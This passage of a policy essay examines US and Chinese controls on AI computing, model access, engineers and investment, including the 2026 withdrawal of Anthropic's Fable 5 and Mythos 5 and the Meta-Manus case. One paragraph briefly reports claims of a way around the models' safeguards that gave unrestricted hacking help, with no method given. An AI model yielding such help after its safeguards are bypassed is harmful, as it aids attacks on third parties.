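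### Buying answers instead of chip time

A company can also benefit from advanced chips without renting any, by paying to use a finished model. The two proposals by Heim and co-authors mostly do not cover this. Egan and Heim focused on training, and the 2024 paper's definition of a compute provider excluded services that offer ready-made models.

AI companies have also set their own restrictions. Usually, a company lists the countries it supports and refuses accounts from anywhere else. In September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, also barred companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions, such as China, wherever they operate. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore would lose access even though Singapore is a supported location.

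Anthropic did not need a new law to do this, because a supplier can generally choose its customers. The ban applies from a customer's first question, with no threshold like the 12,000,000 TPP in the November rule. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and a customer it turns away can try another AI company.

The bar is hard to enforce because a login doesn't reveal who owns the user's employer. It shows an internet address, a device and perhaps a payment card, all of which the user can disguise. Anthropic can investigate a company that wants a large contract, but it can't investigate everyone who signs up with a credit card.

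In 2026 Anthropic reported large-scale copying of its models through fraudulent accounts. In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer collects many of a model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the limits of export law. Closing the accounts stops further copying, but the developer can still use the answers it has collected, just as a customer who rents chips can keep the trained model after the rental ends.

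Fraudulent accounts work because each can look like an ordinary small customer. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), checks on training usually concern a few identifiable companies that commit to long jobs, while model providers receive enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found that 15 had a basis in commercial technology. But that assessment assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have no more than medium skill, and a foreign AI laboratory is more skilled than that.

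### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it turned the models off for everyone.

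The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* says that quickly sorting the users of such a widely distributed product is nearly impossible. In the 2024 paper's terms, Anthropic was a very effective enforcer but could not act as a verifier.

Accounts differ on what prompted the letter. Mayer Brown cites reports that a US company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users unrestricted help with hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a rival claim that Anthropic had shared powerful versions with a South Korean telecom company without White House permission.

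#### The legal basis

Commerce did not rely on the control on model weights, which was still in the regulations in June but BIS had never enforced. In March 2026, BIS withdrew a draft rule meant to rescind parts of the wider framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Harvard essay treats the control as rescinded in May 2025, but BIS had only announced then that it would not enforce it. A control on weights would have been a poor fit anyway, because someone who asks Fable a question never receives its weights.

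The letter cited two other powers, which Mayer Brown describes. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a license for specific transactions if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by letter, without publishing a rule.

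Both powers depend on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, so Commerce had to treat answering a foreigner's question as one of these. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote software in its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. The regulations count the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a chatbot is hard to fit into that category, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its code, weights or design.

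Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with enough of a model's answers could copy its abilities, a process called distillation, so access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The essay counters that the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. It would be strange to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

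The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But in his letter, Lutnick named the two models and did not say which answers or controlled items Commerce had in mind.

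On the published arguments, the legal basis for the letter looks weak, partly because of the letter's scope. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation Commerce cited concerns listed countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, also weakens the government's case, as it does for the November 2026 rule.

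#### From foreign users to trusted partners

Commerce soon lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26, it sent a letter dropping the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A letter of June 30 ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) writes that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

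After sorting millions of users by nationality failed, officials checked customers differently, by approving a short list of named organizations. OpenAI did something similar on the same day. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a government with secret criteria could favor its friends, for example by letting only one US political party have the latest model before an election. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that privately negotiated terms leave no guidance for the next company. The government still had not published its framework for such releases in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open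 Questions*. A short list is much easier to enforce than a nationality test, but it gives officials considerable power over who may buy.

### Resellers and borrowed logins

A check on the account holder can miss whoever uses the account. For example, a check on NowNaw Japan would have missed Tencent, the reported user of the Osaka chips. Egan and Heim anticipated this and asked providers to investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets its machines. Under the 2024 proposal, foreign resellers would instead check their own customers.

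For large clusters, the provider's ignorance is not very convincing as an excuse. Egan and Heim note that orders on this scale usually go through a sales team, which has to find out whether the customer can pay. A reseller with capital of 10 million yen that orders 5,000 B200s is clearly ordering for someone else, and Datasection could have refused to sign until it learned who that was. (It may well have known.)

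Shared accounts are a harder problem. A properly verified American company can lend its login to a contractor in Beijing, and the provider has only indirect signs of this, such as the contractor's internet address. A provider can require customers to control who uses their accounts and close the accounts of those that don't. This is reasonable for a company renting thousands of chips but much less realistic for a family sharing a chatbot subscription.

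### Privacy and cost

The checks also require a provider to hold sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. Home addresses and identity numbers are valuable to thieves, and a foreign company may not want an American provider to pass its details to the US government. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposals concern few companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's generally protect individuals more strictly than firms. Providers could also share most records only when a warrant or reporting duty requires it.

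These replies are convincing for large rentals but much less so for finished models. Users of finished models are often individuals, who may be asking about an illness or a legal dispute. To apply the June letter properly, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or residency from every American who wanted to keep using Fable.

Banking gives some idea of what it costs companies to police their customers for the government. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. By comparison, the US Treasury's financial crime agency was due to receive $229 million in the 2024 budget, less than 0.6% of what the institutions spent in the United States.

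Customer checks would probably burden cloud providers less than AI companies, because only the providers' largest customers would need a thorough check. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. If a provider spent $100,000 investigating a customer of that size, the check would add 0.2% to the bill. Investigating a chatbot subscriber as thoroughly would cost far more than most subscribers will ever pay.

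Official estimates of the burden can be very low. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the January 2026 rule to add 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include the time a Chinese cloud company would need to check its customers and compile a list of remote users.

### Whether providers want to know

The most serious doubt about this view is that the firm that knows most about a customer also earns money from that customer. The Osaka contract was worth $406 million to Datasection. Megaspeed, if its records are accurate, received deposits from Alibaba's unit large enough to pay for machines, and a provider that depends on a customer's money in this way has a strong reason not to ask it awkward questions. In the hard-drive case, the operator asked the Chinese developer to work through a Malaysian company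 once suppliers began to audit end users more strictly.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Customers responded by splitting their payments to stay below the reporting limit. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties on cloud providers, and suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

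Penalties can make providers too cautious. A provider that risks a large fine for serving a forbidden customer, and nothing for refusing a lawful one, will tend to refuse any customer with a Chinese name on its board. Setting a size threshold for checks limits this problem, because small customers are never investigated. Clear criteria would help too, which is one reason to take the i2Coalition's complaint about vague standards seriously, even if its members also wanted to avoid the work of checking customers.

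Fines also don't reach providers abroad. If only American providers had to check their customers, those who valued privacy or had something to hide could go elsewhere. Governments faced the same problem with banks and responded with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere are then supposed to check customers from those countries more closely. Egan and Heim proposed a similar international body for computing. BIS does part of this by attaching conditions to American chips, but the countries that host the data centers did not write those conditions.

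## The view that control should follow engineers and capital

If Indosat closed INF Tech's account, INF Tech would still have its engineers, code and funding, and could look for another provider. The United States and China both have rules for the people and money behind AI companies, and some of those rules apply wherever the chips are.

The argument for following engineers is that skilled people are harder to replace than rented servers. The Chinese developer in the hard-drive case could swap its Singaporean subsidiary for a Malaysian company, but no data center could have supplied the staff who prepared the data and the training program. Prices suggest the same. Press estimates put Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Manus had 105 employees, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the deal, so Meta paid roughly $19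 million to $24 million per employee. (It was also buying a product with more than $100 million in annual revenue.)

The argument for following capital is that money pays for both the staff and the chips. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, as saying capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Investors may also bring advice, contacts and a reputation that helps with recruiting.

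US chip controls are based on a different assumption, that Chinese companies have plenty of engineers and money but are short of chips. Both views could be right if the scarce people are the few who have already trained a leading model.

### US rules for engineers

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Nvidia would need a license to show the confidential design of a controlled chip to a visiting Chinese engineer in California, just as it would to send the drawings to China. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. Freshfields notes that remote access to controlled technology can also be an export.

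Engineers who run a rented cluster seldom need secrets about chip design or manufacturing, and their work does not teach them any. They upload their own code and data, start the job, deal with failures and collect the results. They can read Nvidia's public manuals because the regulations do not control published information. The deemed-export rule limits what foreigners can learn from American companies, but an engineer can learn the main skill needed, managing large training runs, at a company in Shanghai.

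The other US rule covers "United States persons", who include citizens and permanent residents. Wherever they live, they may need a license to support the military, intelligence and weapons work on the export control statute's closed list, even if they export nothing. Qi Yuan, INF Tech's founder, would need an export license to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, but not to train one for a bank. Freshfields adds that some work also needs a license from the Treasury office that runs US sanctions.

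In October 2022 BIS also began to require licenses for US persons who help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. That rule covers chip production, so an American who only kept ByteDance's servers running in Malaysia would generally fall outside it too.

Congress could add large training runs for Chinese companies to the list. This would affect people like Qi, but not most of the staff. The four engineers with the hard drives worked for a Chinese company, and if they were Chinese citizens, the United States had no jurisdiction over them based on nationality.

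### China's controls on AI staff and technology

China has that claim, and in 2026 it began to use it more widely. In July its cabinet, the State Council, published border rules that took effect on September 15. The authorities can now bar a citizen from leaving if that person has endangered industrial or technological security by breaking rules on technology exports or imports, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

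Unnamed sources describe separate travel restrictions on people who have not broken any rule. Since early 2026, some top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). By late September, officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Such limits used to apply mostly to managers of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading scholars. The measures are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted employee's family.

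These controls may keep knowledge in China, but they do little to limit remote computing, because an engineer who can't fly to Kuala Lumpur can still log in to computers there from Beijing. They would hinder a developer that preferred to send its engineers abroad with hard drives, but only if those engineers were senior enough to need permission to travel. There are no public figures on how many people have asked to travel, how many of them were refused, or how many would otherwise have taken jobs abroad.

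China also requires licenses to export certain technologies. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) states that core AI algorithms are on the restricted list. Chambers reads the list more narrowly. The list's entry on information processing (item 96) covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Chambers' reading seems safer because it follows the wording of the entry. The training program that the four engineers took to Malaysia would therefore have needed a license only if a specific entry covered it, not simply because it was AI software.

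### How the United States screens outbound investment

The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program restricts what Americans may invest in abroad. It covers investments in companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing and have specified links to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. President Biden ordered the program in August 2023, and it took effect on January 2, 2025 under the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

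The program prohibits some investments and requires investors to report others to the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that officials do not review deals case by case, as they do when foreigners invest in the United States. Investors have to work out for themselves which rule applies to a deal.

For AI, Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* lists two main grounds for prohibition:

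- The company develops a system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use.
- The company develops a system whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

Investors must report deals with developers of some less sensitive systems, including those whose training took more than 10²³ operations. A cluster of 2,304 H100s, the same number of chips as in INF Tech's cluster, could perform that many operations in about 12 hours at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers.

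The compute test has an advantage over most export rules because it applies wherever the chips are. A Chinese company uses as many operations to train a model in Jakarta as it would in Shanghai. But the investor has to find out how much computing the company has used, and the company has good reason not to disclose a figure high enough to rule out the investment.

In December 2025 Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Before that, the program relied on the executive order and emergency powers, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. The existing rules stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by March 13, 2027.

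#### The proposed ban on AI investments

The Treasury published its proposed replacement on October 22, 2026. It would prohibit investments in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is changing too fast for a single number to identify the advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The new definition includes robots, self-driving vehicles, drones and agent software, which carries out tasks by calling on a model.

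A ban on all AI investments is easier for a fund to follow than a rule based on a count of operations. But it would treat a start-up that makes warehouse robots much like a developer of leading models, which seems hard to justify on security grounds alone.

The proposal's exceptions include investments of $50,000 or less and many stock purchases. An American could presumably still buy Alibaba's shares on a stock exchange, even though Alibaba is one of the biggest renters of computing power in the region. This exception makes some sense because the money normally goes to another shareholder rather than to Alibaba, and a small shareholder has no say in how the company is run.

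#### Evidence of effect

The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure shows that some investors take the rules seriously, but it leaves out the deals they abandoned, where most of the effect would be. It also does not show whether any Chinese developer raised less money or trained a smaller model because of the rules.

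Enforcement has been modest so far. In July 2026 the Treasury fined a US company $200,000 for not reporting its subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to AiSeek's online news summary *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026). A fine of more than twice the investment should worry small investors. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Congress authorized up to $150 million to run the program, but the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff.

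### Leases, loans and shareholders

Much of the money for a data center comes from customers and lenders, who may never buy shares in an AI company. Under their contracts, one party can pay for the chips, another can own them and a third can use them.

According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, so one of these contracts can last for the chips' whole useful life. The customer then pays for nearly all the chips' use, although the provider remains their legal owner.

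Accountants have dealt with this problem for decades. Under US accounting standards, a customer that leases a piece of equipment for most of its remaining life must generally record the lease much like a purchase on credit. BIS does not use such a test, and the threshold in its November 2026 rule does not depend on the length of the contract.

Loans bring in another party. A provider can borrow money to buy chips and pledge them to the lender, as the US cloud company CoreWeave did in 2023 when it raised $2.3 billion. The arrangement usually works like this:

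1. The provider signs a customer to a long rental contract.
2. A lender advances most of the price of the chips and takes both the chips and the rental income as security.
3. The customer's rent repays the loan.
4. If the payments stop, the lender can take the chips and sell them or find another customer.

The Osaka cluster can illustrate the arithmetic, although there is no evidence in the earlier account of its financing that Datasection borrowed in this way. If a bank had lent 80% of the price of the chips, or about $218 million, rent of about $11.3 million a month would cover the loan in 20 months, before interest and running costs. The bank would have paid for most of the chips, Datasection would own them, and Tencent would reportedly be using them.

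Such a lender would want to know who was behind NowNaw Japan, since the firm was too small to have guaranteed the rent itself. Regulators could learn a good deal from lenders, who check customers for their own protection. Regulators would also need to watch what happens after a default, when a bank with no interest in AI may have thousands of controlled chips to sell.

Shareholders are less involved with the machines. The Qatari company Ooredoo has a stake in Indosat, so some of the profit from INF Tech's rent may end up in Qatar. Ooredoo can receive that profit without knowing what INF Tech is training.

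US investment screening reaches only some of these arrangements. The COINS Act covers loans, joint ventures and property leases as well as shares, according to Mondaq's *US Law Will Widen Constraints on Outbound Investments*. A US bank's loan to a Chinese AI developer could therefore fall under the new rules, but a loan to a Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer probably would not, because the borrower is neither Chinese nor an AI developer. The mention of leases probably changes little for rented chips. The 2024 rule already covered leases, but only where an American leased property in China to set up or expand a business in a restricted field.

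The proposed rule might cover a few more providers. Rhodium Group explains that it would apply to companies whose management a Chinese person can direct "by contract". A customer might have that power if it has financed a provider's machines and holds them as security, as Alibaba's unit did with Megaspeed's subsidiary. The provider would also have to work in a restricted field, such as supercomputing. But the screening applies to American investors, and the deposits in Megaspeed's records came from a unit of Alibaba, which could pay them without an American investor.

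### Manus between two governments

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet, write reports and carry out other tasks with little supervision. Chambers traces it to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022, whose engineers reportedly developed the first version. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. That spring Benchmark, a US venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board.

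In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining the US company Meta.

#### The American claim

The US Treasury looked into whether Benchmark's investment in Manus fell under the outbound rules, since Benchmark was American and Manus had Chinese roots. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify the review because Manus had moved to Singapore. The compute test also fit poorly, because Manus had built its agent largely on models trained by other companies. A start-up can have a valuable AI product without doing a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

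Two changes in the 2026 proposal would make a similar case easier for the Treasury. Agent software would count as AI however much compute was used to train it, and a company's "principal place of business" could be where it mainly operates rather than where it is formally headquartered. Rhodium Group thinks the second change is probably meant to prevent another case like Manus. It would work best against a company that moved its registration but left its engineers in China. Manus had also moved most of its team, so the new test might not have covered it after the summer of 2025.

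#### The Chinese claim

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. On April 27, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The published decision was a single sentence. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes.

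On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. China used its security review of foreign investment, which applies to money coming into China. Chambers reconstructs the legal reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity within China that a foreigner carries out "directly or indirectly".
2. The early research, the founders and the first company were in China, and the same product and team continued after the move.
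3. Meta's purchase of the Singapore company would therefore give it control of a project with roots in China.
4. The review covers foreign control of important information technology, so officials could prohibit the deal.

The announcement referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. Manus still had two active affiliates in Beijing, according to TechNode.

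China never publicly found that Manus had broken its technology-export or data rules. The ministry had only listed them as subjects to assess. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Meta could be right about the export rules without that affecting the security decision, which was final under Chinese law and could not be appealed in court.

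#### How it ended

Meta gave way. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. On August 11 Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the acquisition. By early September it was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was less settled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder.

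Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its investment review to undo a cross-border AI deal. The case shows that a government can stop a sale between two foreign companies if the business still has strong links to its territory. It is weaker evidence that a government can keep expertise in the country, because Manus remained based in Singapore after the split and Meta had worked with its team for months. Neither government's claim depended on where Manus's computing was done, so the case offers little evidence about whether either could have stopped the company from renting chips.

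### Objections and replies

One objection to the Chinese travel rules is that they restrict free movement. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reports analysts' concern about how broad the new exit bans are. China's internet regulator replied that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers. That is some reassurance about the published rules, but it does not help an executive's husband or daughter who needs permission to go on holiday.

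The restrictions could also backfire. A Bloomberg report, relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If they leave, China would lose some of its best engineers before they were important enough to need approval to travel abroad.

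Critics of US rules on foreign nationals worry more about the harm to research. A laboratory may have to get a license before a foreign colleague can join a project, or keep that person away from part of the work. The June 2026 letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Defenders can point out that the export regulations exclude published information and most basic research intended for publication. This is a good answer for universities but a weaker one for AI companies, which keep much of their best work secret and employ many foreigners.

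Investment rules can hurt research too. The Treasury's proposal would also restrict investments in Chinese biotechnology, and Rhodium Group describes a concern that US drug companies would lose access to Chinese discoveries while European competitors kept it. The US government could press its allies to adopt similar rules. The European Union has begun to consider its own program, according to Skadden.

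People and money can also move quickly. An engineer can leave Alibaba for a start-up unknown to regulators, and a fund manager can open a new fund in another country. Rules that apply to the person are harder to avoid by moving. A Chinese citizen is still a Chinese citizen after changing jobs, and the Treasury's proposal would require American executives at foreign companies to report certain deals that they knowingly direct.

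That reply works better for engineers than for capital. A leading engineer takes years to train, but a company that only needs to pay for chips can use any investor's money equally well. Manus raised $75 million in Benchmark's round. If Megaspeed's internal records are accurate, a single deposit from Alibaba's Singapore unit was 28 times as large.

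## The view that rented access should stay open

Until November 2026, Alibaba could legally rent almost any amount of computing from a company like Megaspeed. Nvidia is the most prominent of those who think the United States was right to allow this. In statements quoted in The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, the company says export controls have already "forfeited the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors" and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next." Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

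Tan reports that industry groups have also resisted the Remote Access Security Act. Tan sets out much of the policy case for open access, but expects that Washington will eventually need some restriction if it keeps trying to hold back Chinese AI.

Nvidia would lose sales under a restriction, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but not to dismiss them. Supporters of a restriction have commercial interests too. Anthropic, which wants policymakers to tighten limits on Chinese developers' access to compute, competes with those developers.

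### Ending a rental

A Chinese company that buys a chip keeps it even if US policy later changes. Earlier generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. A chip sold in 2026 could still be used that way in 2030, whereas a provider can end a rental by closing the account. If the United States may someday want to slow China down quickly, it is better off having Chinese companies rent chips than own them.

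The market's reaction in the first weeks of the November 2026 rule, well before the February 2027 licensing deadline, supports this argument. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The Emirati company DAMAC, reportedly a supplier of Nvidia computing to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of American and British reporting.

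But the customer keeps any model it has already trained. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A White House official then accused Moonshot of accessing restricted Nvidia chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. If that is true, ending the rental now would hinder only Moonshot's next model.

A provider can cut off a customer only while the chips are still in the data center. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The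 operators now trying to sell their chips create a similar risk, since a second-hand buyer may be harder to trace than the original one.

### Watching the customer

Renting could also help the United States learn what Chinese AI developers are doing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. It could not do the same with a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Tan suggests that US intelligence agencies might use rented access to learn about Chinese developers' abilities, but says it is an open question how valuable that would be.

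This works best when the provider is American, and Chinese companies seem to know that. Tan thinks they most likely prefer data centers in third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence in the United States. INF Tech didn't rent from an American provider, and reportedly neither did Tencent.

There is little sign that open access has given the US government a clear picture. BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI firms reach Nvidia hardware overseas only in the summer of 2026, after Kimi K3 came out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed estimate from April 2026, reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would say, when asked, what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China. US agencies may know more than they publish.

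ChinaTalk proposes requiring customer checks, even if the government doesn't use them to stop anyone. That seems the most sensible version of the visibility argument. It supports open access with a register of large customers, close to what Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, rather than the unregulated access that existed until November. The new rule may give BIS more information than it had before, because companies that want to keep serving large Chinese customers have to apply for licenses. Exporters using the exemption for American-owned data centers must also file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

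### Keeping developers on American chips

Nvidia was making the market-share argument before the debate over remote access began. In its statement against the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia called leadership in computing and software "a cornerstone of American strength and influence worldwide". Developers who train on Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. A Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to switch.

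This view has some merit. Chinese chips passed 50% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026, but Nvidia still dominates the training of leading models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Renting abroad probably helps explain the difference, since it gives the developers with the most demanding work access to Nvidia chips.

The benefit to the United States is less clear. Nvidia gets the revenue, but Chinese developers that compete with American AI companies also benefit. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a way to spread. A customer in Brazil might use a Chinese model running on Nvidia chips, which benefits Nvidia but hurts OpenAI.

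Tan reports a related worry that some data center operators in other countries may switch to Chinese chips if they have to investigate every customer before using American ones. This risk is small while Chinese suppliers have few chips to export, but it would grow if they had more.

### A threat that works once

Tan writes that the US administration can "pull this lever only once". While Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off and ask for something in return for keeping access open. Once it cuts them off, they adapt, and it can no longer use the threat.

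A government can bargain with a restriction already in force by offering to lift it, so "only once" is too strong. The United States suspended the affiliates rule after it had taken effect, as part of the rare-earth truce with China. The November rule makes such bargaining fairly easy because BIS decides license applications case by case and can approve more when relations improve.

Waiting also weakens the threat, because Chinese chips are getting better. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, and Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer of H200s as lukewarm. Supporters of restriction add that closing the rental market would make those H200s more attractive, and so give Washington more to bargain with. In early 2026, the US government reopened sales of H200s to China in the same month that the House voted to let BIS restrict remote access. The Institute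 for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says these developments sent "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted.

The arguments from market share and leverage are also in tension. Dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if China believes Washington might cut off the supply, and that belief gives China a good reason to build its own chips.

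### Are the clusters too small?

Some doubt that the rentals matter much for leading models. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune such a model (adjust one that someone else has trained) but "orders of magnitude fewer" than the company would need to train a new one.

Whether that is right depends on the size of the training run. The table shows how long three of the known clusters would need for runs of different sizes, assuming that every chip is as fast as a B200 and that the clusters run at 40% of their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers.

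| Cluster | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,304 chips | 56 days | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Tencent in Osaka, 5,000 chips | 26 days | 8.5 months | 7 years |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, 36,000 chips (planned) | 4 days | 36 days | 1 year |

Tan's point therefore holds for INF Tech but not for the largest renters. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which makes it hard to argue that rented clusters are too small.

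Another reason for doubt, according to ChinaTalk, is that communication delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using their overseas chips for large-scale training. This is true of a single run spread over distant sites, but not of a run on 36,000 chips in one place, where only the engineers are far away.

### How much computing China has

ChinaTalk measured computing power in H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. It estimated each source separately.

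| Source | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
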